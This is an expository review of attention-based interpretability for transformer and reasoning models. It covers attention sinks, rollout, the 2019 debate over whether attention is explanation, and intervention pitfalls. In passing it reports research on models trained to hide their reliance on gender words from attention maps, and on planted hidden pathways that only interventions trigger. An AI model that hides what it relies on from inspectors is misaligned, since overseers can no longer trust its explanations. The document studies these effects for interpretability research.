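They confirmed this by removing the parts one at a time. Across 300 short texts, tokens in the second half gave the first position an average of 56% of their attention across most layers. Erasing the first token's own vector left this figure unchanged. Replacing its position vector with the one for position 2 cut the figure to 2%, and removing the constant part of the queries cut it to 25%. So the first word lights up in a GPT-2 heat map because of its position, not its meaning. Other models form sinks without position vectors, constant query terms or feed-forward networks, so the mechanism must differ between architectures. Ran-Milo and colleagues do not claim to explain why sinks are useful.

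### The sink's share as a volume control

Sinks also change how to read the weights on all the other tokens. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show that if the sink's value vector is approximately zero, a head's output at position $t$ is

$$O_t \approx (1 - A_{t,\text{sink}})\sum_{j \neq \text{sink}} \tilde{A}_{t,j}\, v_j, \qquad \tilde{A}_{t,j} = \frac{A_{t,j}}{1 - A_{t,\text{sink}}}$$

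The sum is what the head would output if the sink weren't there, and the factor in front scales it down. Suppose a head at "leaves" puts 0.95 of its attention on the sink, 0.04 on 84 and 0.01 on 12. A researcher who drops the sink and rescales the remaining weights will find 0.8 of the attention on 84, but the head's actual output is only a twentieth of what it would be without the sink.

Removing heads like this often makes little difference. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Accuracy on MMLU hardly changed when they removed the heads that put the most attention on the start-of-text token. The token itself may still matter, since earlier work found that models trained with it can do much worse without it.

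### Sinks inside reasoning traces

Sinks can also form far into a reasoning trace, so excluding the first token is not enough. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and two larger models reasoning through maths problems, and identifies tokens with unusually high attention weights in each layer. Besides the sinks at the start, it reports "secondary sinks", for example at tokens 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530.

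These tokens are ordinary in the early layers. In the 14B model, the feed-forward network in layer 22 turns their vectors towards the first token's vector and makes them very long. Afterwards, their keys and values are short, like the first token's, and the tokens attract a significant share of attention, though less than the first token does. The effect lasts 2 to 22 layers.

Because the vectors line up so closely, Wong and colleagues could detect sinks without searching the attention weights. They computed the cosine similarity between each token's vector and the first token's vector in the same layer (1 means the same direction) and counted anything above 0.95 as a sink. They then ran the 14B model's traces for 30 competition problems through many other models:

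| Model | Layers where secondary sinks form | Number found in 30 traces |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | none | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | mostly 11 and 12 | 1,284 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 22 | 75 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | almost all 38 | 52 |
| QwQ-32B | almost all 38 | 38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 134 |
| Qwen3-32B | mostly 7 to 9 | 33,727 |

Nearly all the models with secondary sinks are Qwen models or models built on them, such as R1-Distill-Qwen. Wong and colleagues found no secondary sinks in Llama-3.1 or CodeLlama.

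On an attention map, a secondary sink appears as a bright vertical stripe in the middle of the trace, as would an intermediate result that many later steps use. In Qwen3-14B, line breaks and spaces each make up about a fifth of the secondary sinks, and the digits 0, 1, 2 and 9 together make up almost a third. In a maths trace, a reader could easily mistake a heavily attended digit for an important value. A method that scores whole sentences by the attention they receive, as *Thought Anchors* does, could rank a sentence highly because of one such digit or line break. Restricting the measurement to middle and late layers doesn't help, because many secondary sinks form there.

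Wong and colleagues describe these tokens as semantically uninformative, and the short value vectors support that description. But the vectors don't show how secondary sinks affect the text a model writes, so some of the digits may still matter to the answer.

They also suggest that secondary sinks arise to support reasoning. Their main evidence is that the sinks become far more common after training on large amounts of mathematics. On the same traces, Qwen2-7B has 7 and Qwen2-Math-7B has 68,709. Secondary sinks also appear at the depth where attention to the first token is weakest, so they may compensate for its decline. Their results for other models fit the suggestion less well. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek trained to write long reasoning traces, has 75 secondary sinks, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-14B has 87. R1-Distill-Llama-8B had the same kind of training and has none,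 so a model can evidently learn to reason at length without them. If secondary sinks do help, they probably don't do so by passing on the content of a step, because their value vectors are short.

### Mixing across layers

Attention to a token with a long value vector can still be misleading, because by the middle layers that vector may contain more about other tokens than about the word at its own position. *SyncThink* (2026) describes a possible case. In early layers, the model it examines attends evenly across the reasoning trace, but in deeper layers attention moves to the marker that ends the trace. The paper interprets this as the marker collecting a compressed version of the reasoning, and calls it a "Reasoning Attention Sink". If this is right, the marker would contribute a great deal, unlike a sink in the usual sense. Long value vectors at the marker would be consistent with a summary,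 and activation patching could test whether the marker holds information the answer depends on.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how well attention weights in each layer reflect the importance of the input words. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the model has to use "key" and ignore "cabinets". They blanked out each word in turn to see how much the prediction depended on it, then compared these effects with the attention weights at the position used for the prediction. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second, −0.11 in the third and only 0.29 in the last. The weights in the higher layers were also nearly uniform, so a plot of them showed little pattern.

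### Attention rollout

To trace attention back to the input words, Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout, which multiplies the weights through the layers:

$$\bar{A}^{\ell} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{\ell} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \bar{A}^{L}\,\bar{A}^{L-1}\cdots\bar{A}^{1}$$

The matrix $A^{\ell}$ contains the attention weights in layer $\ell$, averaged over heads. The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector forward. The entry $R_{ij}$ estimates how much of the final vector at position $i$ came from input token $j$.

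Suppose a model has two layers. In the first, "and" gives half its attention to 84 and half to itself. In the second, "leaves" gives 0.6 of its attention to "and". The raw attention weight from "leaves" to 84 is zero in both layers. Rollout halves the two weights on the path from "leaves" through "and" to 84, then multiplies them, which gives 84 a share of 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075.

On the verb task, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with the blanking effects from 0.29 to 0.71. Attention flow, a related method that treats the weights as pipe capacities, did about as well (0.70), but its computing time can grow with the fourth power of the number of tokens, a serious obstacle for long traces. The gains were much smaller on a pretrained sentence-sentiment classifier, where the last layer's correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. *Transformer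 Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also objects that Abnar and Zuidema did not test either method on benchmarks where the relevant words are known independently of the model.

Rollout accounts for mixing between positions but not for what the heads move. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) point out in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* that it leaves out the value and output matrices, normalisation and the feed-forward networks. Rollout also simplifies by weighting attention and the residual stream equally. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) added residual connections and normalisation to their norm-based analysis and found that attention between tokens changed the vectors less than researchers had assumed. Giving attention a fixed half may therefore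 overstate the mixing.

Sinks cause a worse problem in models that generate text. Suppose every position gives half its attention to the first token in every layer. After averaging with $I$, each layer moves a quarter of the remaining share to the first token, where it stays because that token can attend only to itself. After 32 layers, the share left for all other tokens together is $0.75^{32}$, or about 0.01%. Abnar and Zuidema's models could attend to later tokens. They warned that rollout would favour early tokens in models that cannot, and recommended normalising for the number of positions each token can attend to.

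Biccari and colleagues analyse a more general form of this convergence. They measure how much the rows of a rollout table differ with

$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|$$

When $\kappa$ is small, every row is close to the average row, so rollout gives nearly the same sources for every position. In the transformers studied, which were trained to predict people's age from metabolic measurements, $\kappa$ fell with depth. Multiplying many tables of attention weights can by itself make the rows similar, so their similarity is not evidence that the model has learned which inputs matter.

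Rollout also treats each reasoning token as an original input, so it can trace attention back to a token such as 84 but not to the earlier forward pass that computed it.

### Corrections for a reasoning trace

A careful measurement multiplies each attention weight by the length of the token's transformed vector before averaging over heads, because that vector can be long in one head and short in another.

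It also looks for sinks in every layer and throughout the text, with a threshold that suits the length of the trace. Su and colleagues quote a criterion that requires the total attention a token receives to exceed 1,000 times the average. The attention each position gives out sums to 1, so the average total received is also 1, and no token in a text of 1,000 tokens can meet the criterion. Tokens late in a trace are also less likely to meet it because fewer positions can attend to them. Wong and colleagues avoid this bias by dividing the total by the number of positions that could attend to the token.

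If a token has a high score and short value vectors, a researcher can set those vectors to zero and see whether the output changes. Fu and colleagues did this for the first token and found that performance barely dropped. If the output barely changes, the token is safe to exclude, provided the paper also reports how much attention it received.

Newer architectures need different corrections. GPT-OSS adds a learned number to the softmax denominator, so its weights on real tokens sum to less than 1, and the missing share replaces the attention sink. Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. A head can have a sharp attention pattern with no sink and still contribute little because its gate is near 0, so the weights need to be multiplied by the gate. Rizwan and colleagues report that 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use a form of attention without softmax weights, so an ordinary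 attention map can cover only the other 24.

None of these corrections separates information about the word at a position from information that earlier layers moved there. A norm-weighted map with sinks removed can show that "leaves" receives a lot of its input from the position of 84, but not whether the computation at "leaves" uses the number.

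## The dispute over whether attention explains a model's output

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether a model's attention weights show what its output depends on. The first experiments used small text classifiers, networks that read a document and output a label. Most had a single layer of attention, and none generated text. People still cite these results for and against using attention maps to explain reasoning models, so it matters which results depend on details of those early networks.

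### Shuffled and adversarial weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked mainly with BiLSTMs, which process a text word by word in both directions and produce one vector per word. An attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, finding diabetes in hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about news articles.

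"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction.

For the agreement test, they compared attention's ranking of the words with rankings from two other measures. These were the gradient of the prediction with respect to each word's input, and leave-one-out importance, which is the change in the prediction when they deleted the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation for which 0.4 means that two measures put about 70% of word pairs in the same order. Average correlations with attention were between 0.08 and 0.47 for gradients, and between 0.05 and 0.44 for leave-one-out.

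The BiLSTM was probably part of the reason. With an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlations with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. A BiLSTM's vector at "waste" can contain information about every other word in the review, so a large weight there isn't necessarily a large weight on the word "waste".

The first experiment shuffled each document's attention weights 100 times, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, to test whether different weights would change the prediction. In many cases the prediction hardly changed, even when one word had originally had most of the weight. For one negative film review, the median change in the predicted probability was 0.006.

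They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but keep the prediction within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). In the same review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the adversarial weights emphasised "was", but the model still gave the review a 1% probability of being positive. For many documents, the new weights were almost as different from the originals as two sets of weights can be. The main exception was the records of patients whom the model classed as diabetic. A few words probably indicated the diagnosis, and moving attention off them changed the prediction.

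Jain and Wallace concluded that people shouldn't treat attention weights of this kind as explanations. They also cautioned that gradients and leave-one-out scores aren't ground truth for importance either, and that a trained attention layer might never produce the adversarial weights.

### "Attention is not not Explanation"

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that Jain and Wallace had not shown that any model would produce their alternative attention weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all its others, but Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each document, without using those parameters. The reply proposes four tests, all on BiLSTM classifiers with two possible labels.

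"Attention is not not Explanation" first tests whether a model needs learned attention weights. It compares the model with a control that is identical except that it gives every word the same weight. On two news-sorting tasks, the F1 score hardly fell (from 0.942 to 0.934 and from 0.964 to 0.960), so the paper drops both tasks. If a model does almost as well without learned weights, shuffling those weights can't tell us much about models that need them. On the diabetes task, however, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

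Next they trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. It barely varied for short film reviews, but it varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial weights for those patients less remarkable.

The third test used fixed attention weights in a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights contain information about which words matter, they should help this network too.

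For the fourth, they trained an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original's predictions on all documents while attending as differently as possible. It minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the difference between the two models' predictions, the second is the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts. On IMDb film reviews, one such model had clearly different attention from the original and an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. But for a given change in predictions, its attention could change far less than Jain and Wallace's document-by-document search had suggested.

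The adversary's weights were also much less useful to the simple network, as its F1 scores show:

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews (SST) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
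| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat those the simple network learned on all four tasks, so they are not arbitrary. On both sets of film reviews, the adversary's weights were worse than no weighting. Anaemia was an exception, perhaps because the adversary's attention stayed closer to the original there.

This is good evidence that learned attention picks out informative words, but weaker evidence about what the BiLSTM itself relied on, because its attention weights can help a second network whether or not the BiLSTM depended on them.

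### Why other weights can give the same output

Wiegreffe and Pinter summarise another objection as "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity". Some arithmetic shows why they are right. Suppose a classifier scores each word's vector, averages the scores using the attention weights, and calls a review negative if the result is well below zero. The vectors at "waste" and "was" both score −4, and the one at "movie" scores 0:

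| Weight on "waste" | Weight on "was" | Weight on "movie" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −3.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −3.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

Moving the attention from "waste" to "was" doesn't change the result, but moving it to "movie" removes most of it. The original weights affected the result because they kept the average on vectors with a strong negative score. The choice of weights would be irrelevant only if all three vectors had the same score, because any weights would then give the same average.

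Long documents allow even more alternative sets of attention weights. The average IMDb review in these experiments has 179 tokens. Because its weights must sum to 1, 178 of them can vary freely, and keeping the single output score fixed leaves 177 degrees of freedom. A search through those 177 dimensions would very likely find a much different set of weights with the same output.

Jain and Wallace's result still means that we can't conclude from the high attention weight on "waste" that the model would have decided differently without that weight. The same information was available at "was", presumably because the BiLSTM had spread it there.

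### Erasing attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the narrower question of whether attention weights rank the vectors that enter the attention layer by their importance to the decision. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted label changed. Their classifiers had five or ten labels. Some attended to whole sentences and others directly to words.

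The first test compared the effect of removing the item with the highest attention weight to that of removing a random other item. In the recurrent models that attended to sentences, removing the top sentence changed the label in about 8–12% of documents where removing the random one did not. The reverse was much rarer, so attention identified influential sentences better than chance. But in 84–90% of documents neither removal changed the label, even though most documents had only a handful of sentences.

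They then removed items in order of attention weight, highest first, until the label changed. In many models, the label did not change until most of the items were gone. Removing items in order of gradient instead often changed the label sooner. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did.

The encoder again made a large difference. Models whose encoder mixed in only neighbouring words changed their decisions much earlier than recurrent ones. Models with no encoder changed theirs earlier still, and in these models attention generally did at least as well as gradients. Attention weights seem most informative about words when the words' vectors have mixed little, but a modern transformer mixes them in every layer.

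### Faithful and plausible explanations

Part of the disagreement was about what an explanation has to do. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. Highlighting "waste" in a bad review is plausible regardless of how the model reached its output. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternative attention weights matter little to someone who wants only a plausible explanation, but think someone looking for the one faithful explanation should take them seriously.

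Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because a person who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model reaches its answers.

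In the crates example, the heat map in which "leaves" attends to 84 is plausible because a person would subtract 5 from 84, but that doesn't make it faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also think researchers should ask how faithful an explanation method is for a particular model, task or kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic can always find an input where the explanation doesn't match how the model reached its output.

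In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed that a plausible explanation can be far from faithful. They trained classifiers to tell physicians from surgeons in short biographies, using data in which gender was a strong clue, while discouraging them from attending to words such as "she" or "Mr". In a BERT model, average attention on those words fell from 13.9% to 0.01%, while accuracy stayed at 97.2%. Accuracy was 95.0% with the gender words removed from the text, so the model was evidently still using them.

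Three people then looked at highlighted biographies from BiLSTM versions of the classifier. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention, and none with the manipulated attention. They still rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for capturing the reasons for the prediction, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones.

In some of the models, the information had moved into the vectors of neighbouring words before the attention layer read them. In others, the vectors of the gender words grew longer, which made up for their small attention weights. The experiment shows that a model can rely heavily on a token that gets almost no attention, though ordinary training may not produce such models.

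### From classifiers to models that write

We can't interpret these experiments the same way for decoder models, which write text token by token. The classifiers made their predictions from one weighted average, but a decoder computes one in every head of every layer, and the residual stream carries information past all of them. Changing the weights in one head therefore affects only one of many paths that information can take through the model.

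Serrano and Smith warn that checking whether the model's decision changes is too crude a test for language models, because almost anything can change which of many thousands of tokens comes next. Experiments on decoders therefore usually measure the probability of the original output.

A decoder also takes its own earlier output as input, so the question can affect 79 through the written 84, and the attention weights at "leaves" show only the last step of that path. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links the steps by tracing influence back through the text the model has already written. The paper tests this on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models by deleting sentences in order of their attribution scores and measuring how quickly the original output becomes less probable. Scores that included the tracing did better than the same scores without it in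 all 80 comparisons, half of them on maths problems.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested attention in seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of input tokens with the most attention, removed or replaced the rest, and measured how much of the prediction remained. They did the same with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. A method's win rate is the share of random sets that it beats, so 50% is chance.

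With the other tokens deleted, attention fell below 50% in 4 of 28 combinations of model and task, while gradients fell below 50% in 14. This is almost the opposite of what Serrano and Smith found, although the two studies measure different things. The earlier result that gradients rank inputs better than attention doesn't hold for every model and test.

Whether attention appeared faithful sometimes depended on how the other tokens were removed. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, deleting the other tokens gave attention a win rate of 86.4% for Llama-3.2, while replacing them with tokens from other examples gave 42.6%. For Qwen 2.5, the rates were 77.3% with deletion and 77.5% with replacement. A researcher who used only deletion would have called attention faithful in both models.

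They also found no detectable link between faithfulness and plausibility. Across about 400 examples for each of three models, the correlation between win rate and overlap with the words people had marked was below 0.04 in magnitude. The samples were too small to rule out a weak link.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed the attention weights of four small models as they ran, making every head favour prepositions, articles and punctuation. Some researchers believe these tokens help models keep track of context. Attention to them rose by 16–24%, but this brought no reliable benefit in GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B. In OPT-1.3B, gains and losses roughly cancelled out. There were signs of harm in Llama-3.2-3B, though from only two runs.

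The researchers conclude that average attention mostly reflects a computation that happens elsewhere. Their results don't support a stronger conclusion, because the increase was small in absolute terms (in OPT, from 1.13% to 1.31% per token) and they confirmed it only for tokens five positions back. Adding attention also doesn't test whether the model needed the attention that was already there.

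*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares attention when models obey and disobey an instruction not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, the forbidden word received 1.1% of the attention in failures and 1.2% in successes, and the words "Do not" received 0.6% in both. Attention averaged over heads therefore couldn't distinguish failures from successes, though attention in individual heads might have.

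Some of the evidence from decoders is positive. Attention can predict the effect of removing parts of the input very well when researchers fit a weight for each head to the results of removal experiments, as in the AT2 method. The main lesson that carries over from 2019 is that attention needs to be checked against an intervention. We can't predict from the early correlations and decision changes how such a check will come out for a reasoning model.

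### Interventions that push a model into unfamiliar states

Interventions have problems too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common intervention methods often give a model internal vectors unlike any it produces on ordinary text.

A two-dimensional case shows how this happens. Suppose all of a model's natural vectors lie within distance 1 of the origin, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is at distance 1.41, outside the natural range. They prove that the same thing can happen with almost any shape of natural range.

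Such a vector is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but misleading if it activates a pathway that ordinary text never uses, because the model may then give the expected answer through the wrong mechanism.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, deliberately built cases of this kind. They added hidden pathways to four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell which interventions had succeeded only because of them. In one task, the model continued sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

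Checking whether the altered vector looks unusual is the obvious safeguard, but two common distance measures did worse than guessing on the pronoun task, with AUROCs of 0.21–0.46. Liu and Chen had more success by forcing later neurons back into their normal ranges and measuring how much of the effect disappeared. This usually exposed pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal.

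Interventions that researchers optimise to produce a particular answer were especially prone to the problem. When the planted pathways were of the easily visible kinds, 81–100% of one such method's successes on the pronoun task came mainly through them.

It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, but only for a method deliberately barred from using the directions that carried the real signal. The check for out-of-range neurons can also miss abnormal combinations, so the low figures don't rule the problem out.

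Attention knockout has a simple version of the same fault. Suppose the trace has 60% of a head's attention and the first token, an attention sink, has 30%. Blocking the whole trace multiplies the remaining weights by 2.5, which gives the sink 75%. If the answer then gets worse, the model may have relied on the trace, or later layers may have received an output unlike any in training. Leaving the other weights unchanged doesn't solve this, because the head's output then shrinks in a way that never occurred in training. Serrano and Smith rescaled their weights for that reason.

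### Redundant routes that hide a dependence

An intervention can also understate a layer's importance, because later layers may compensate for the change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer as a result, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, lowered it less. For middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of what the model had lost.

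Removing a layer that normally adds 10 points to the right token's score might lower that score by only 3. A researcher who looked only at the final score would then greatly underestimate what the layer does in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues therefore also measured each layer's direct contribution to the output before and after the removal.

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports that models can compute the same fact through several equivalent sequences of layers. Its experiments can't determine whether a model uses the extra sequences in normal operation or only when an experiment forces it to. The same ambiguity affects every removal test in which the answer doesn't change.

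A model can often get the same information from several places in a reasoning trace, partly because traces often repeat intermediate results. Blocking one sentence at a time could therefore show no effect for any single sentence, even if the answer depends on the trace as a whole. Blocking several sentences together would reveal this dependence, but it also moves the model further from the states it normally operates in.

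### A test with a control and a rival

A removal experiment needs a comparison with random removals, because removing almost anything from a text does some damage. Basu and Chakraborty compared their own test of reasoning steps with an older one that has no random baseline, across 120 combinations of model, task and measure. The results differed in 53 cases, and in 49 of those the explanation counted as faithful under the older test but not under theirs. For one 70-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the supposedly important steps scored 0.95 out of 1 on the older test but beat only 19% of random removals.

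Researchers can test a claim about a particular trace by comparing the intervention with the same intervention on an equal number of other tokens that have similar positions and attention. If the claim is about what a mechanism such as latent tokens contributes, they need a matched control, like the model with equal attention weights that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained.

The experimenter also has to name a rival explanation in advance and choose an intervention for which the two explanations predict different results. For example, if the claim is that the model gets 79 by reading the written 84 when it reaches "leaves", one rival is that it works out 79 from the question, and another is that it reads a copy of 84 from a later token such as "and".

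An experimenter could stop the model just before "leaves" and replace the stored keys and values at 84 with those from a run in which the trace said 94, leaving the rest of the cache unchanged. If the model then writes 89, it read the number from that position. As a control, the experimenter could take the replacement from a trace that reached 84 by a different calculation, such as 14 × 6. This disturbs the cache in a similar way but keeps the number, so the model should still write 79.

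If the model still writes 79 after the first replacement, the number came from somewhere else. The experimenter can then also replace the keys and values of the tokens between 84 and "leaves" with those from the 94 run. An answer of 89 would suggest that those tokens held a copy, while 79 would suggest that the model was working from the question.

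## How answer tokens attend to the reasoning trace

After its reasoning trace, a reasoning model usually writes a short answer for the user that restates the main steps and ends with the result. Two studies have plotted where the answer's tokens attend. In both, attention moves roughly from the beginning of the trace to the end as the model writes the answer.

When answer tokens attend to the reasoning trace, the model may be combining its earlier steps to decide on a result, or it may only be repeating, in order, steps that already reached one. The answer depends on the trace in both cases, but in the second, the model finished reasoning before it began the answer.

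### How much attention the trace receives

*From Reasoning to Answer* examines three small models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The researchers first tested whether the trace helps by replacing it with a ready-made one that said only that the model had finished thinking. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, accuracy was 94.1% with a real trace and 77.5% without one for R1-Llama-8B, 95.4% and 84.8% for R1-Qwen-7B, and 95.6% and 86.8% for R1-Qwen-1.5B. These figures exclude responses that exceeded the length limit or broke the required format, so they probably leave out many of the hardest problems.

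The researchers then measured attention in 100 responses per model to MATH-500 and another 100 to WildBench, a collection of real user requests. They divided each text into six segments: the start-of-text token, the question with its instructions, the marker that opens the trace, the trace, the marker that closes it, and the answer. On average over all heads, answer tokens attended most to the answer itself. The trace and the attention sink at the start of the text also received substantial shares. The question received less, and the two markers received almost nothing.

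These figures measure attention mass, so the trace's lead over the question partly reflects its length. The researchers note that MATH-500 questions are short and lie further from the answer than the trace does. They also conclude that the markers separate segments and probably don't store a summary of the reasoning, which conflicts with the "Reasoning Attention Sink" proposed in *SyncThink*. An average over all heads could easily hide a few that read such a summary.

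### Reasoning-focus heads and the diagonal path

*From Reasoning to Answer* identifies the ten heads in each model in which answer tokens attend most to the reasoning trace, and calls them reasoning-focus heads. Most are in the middle layers: 8–16 in R1-Llama-8B, 14–22 in R1-Qwen-7B and 12–20 in R1-Qwen-1.5B. Eight of the ten were also in the top ten on WildBench, so the selection doesn't depend much on the kind of question.

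A few heads in the earliest layers, such as head 22 in layer 0 of R1-Llama-8B, also scored highly, but their attention maps had no visible structure. These heads spread attention almost evenly over earlier tokens, and the trace got most of the attention because it was long.

For each model, the researchers plotted the attention of one reasoning-focus head on three problems, with positions in the trace running across the plot and positions in the answer down it. Most plots show a bright diagonal line from the top left, which means that the first answer tokens attend to the start of the trace and later ones attend further along. The line often stops near a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the model has typically reached a solution and begins to check it or try another. Some plots contain extra lines parallel to the main one, which the researchers interpret as alternative solutions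 or checks. In other plots, the line continues past the first "wait" because a model sometimes rechecks a step in the middle of a solution.

They conclude that these heads follow the reasoning closely and keep the answer aligned with it. Nine plots of selected heads show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is.

### The "C is 0" error

The researchers also used a reasoning-focus head to look for the source of a mistake. They asked R1-Qwen-1.5B to simplify 4(3r³ + 5r − 6) − 6(2r³ − r² + 4r) and write the result in the form Ar² + Br + C. The correct result is 6r² − 4r − 24, but the model answered 6r² − 4r. Its trace contains the false statement "C is 0".

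Just before this statement, attention averaged over all heads fell mostly on nearby words. But head 2 in layer 16 gave about five times as much weight as the average head to an earlier sentence, "But 0r^3 is just 0, so we can ignore that". The researchers infer that the model confused the vanished r³ term with the constant.

The trace suggests a simpler explanation. Before the highlighted sentence, the model had already left out the −24 when it combined the terms into 0r³ + 6r² − 4r. "C is 0" correctly described that expression, so the mistake happened a step earlier than the head's attention suggests. Reasoning-focus heads also attended to the correct −24 further back, which the researchers take as a sign that a later part of the network mishandled it.

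Two edits to the trace could distinguish between these explanations. The first would reword the highlighted sentence so that it no longer mentions zero. If the model still wrote "C is 0", the supposed confusion wouldn't be the cause. The second would put −24 back into the combined expression and leave the highlighted sentence unchanged.

### Patching the trace's conclusion

*From Reasoning to Answer* also includes an activation-patching experiment on pairs of questions, such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. The researchers ran the model on both questions, then copied the residual stream at one token from the pentagon run into the hexagon run, one layer at a time. Patching the token that states the result, near the end of the trace, had the largest effect.

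They measured the effect with a normalised logit difference:

$$\text{NLD} = \frac{LD - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A logit is the model's score for a token before softmax, and $LD$ is the logit of "5" minus that of "6" after patching. The subscript "clean" refers to the unpatched pentagon run, and "corrupted" to the unpatched hexagon run. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the pentagon answer.

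In the paper's main example, patching the result token in the trace raised this measure to about 0.5. If the model favoured "5" by 4 points for the pentagon and "6" by 4 points for the hexagon, a value of 0.5 would leave the two answers tied. That is a large effect for a single token, but it only brings the model to the point of changing its answer.

The patch worked in earlier layers, but its effect faded in later ones, at about the depth where patching the last tokens before the final result began to work. This suggests that information about the result moves from the trace to the answer in the middle layers, roughly where the reasoning-focus heads are. But the experiment patched the whole residual stream, so it did not show that those heads move the information.

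The task is also artificial. OpenAI's o1 wrote 200 question pairs, but the researchers needed single-token answers and short responses, which left 67 pairs for R1-Qwen-7B, 59 for R1-Llama-8B and 22 for the smallest model. To line up the two runs, they added padding and replaced the endings of both the trace and the answer with standard phrases.

A more basic limit is that the patched token already states the result. The experiment therefore shows that the model can carry a finished result from the trace into its answer, but it doesn't test whether any earlier step matters. The patch also worked better when the trace's conclusion used the same "boxed" formatting command as the final answer. The researchers suggest that this repetition activates induction heads, which match the current text to an earlier occurrence and copy what came next, so at least part of the effect may be copying.

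### Orderly attention and correct answers

Chen and colleagues found the same diagonal in R1-Llama-8B, R1-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking on GSM8K problems. The attention centroid drifted towards the end of the trace as the model wrote its answer. Answer tokens also repeatedly attended to a few places, such as the problem's constraints, the plan and the conclusion. The researchers call this combination "benign self-reading". A soft diagonal remained when they averaged the attention maps of 100 correct solutions per model. On 40 correct solutions to the harder MATH-500 problems, the diagonal was broader and less regular.

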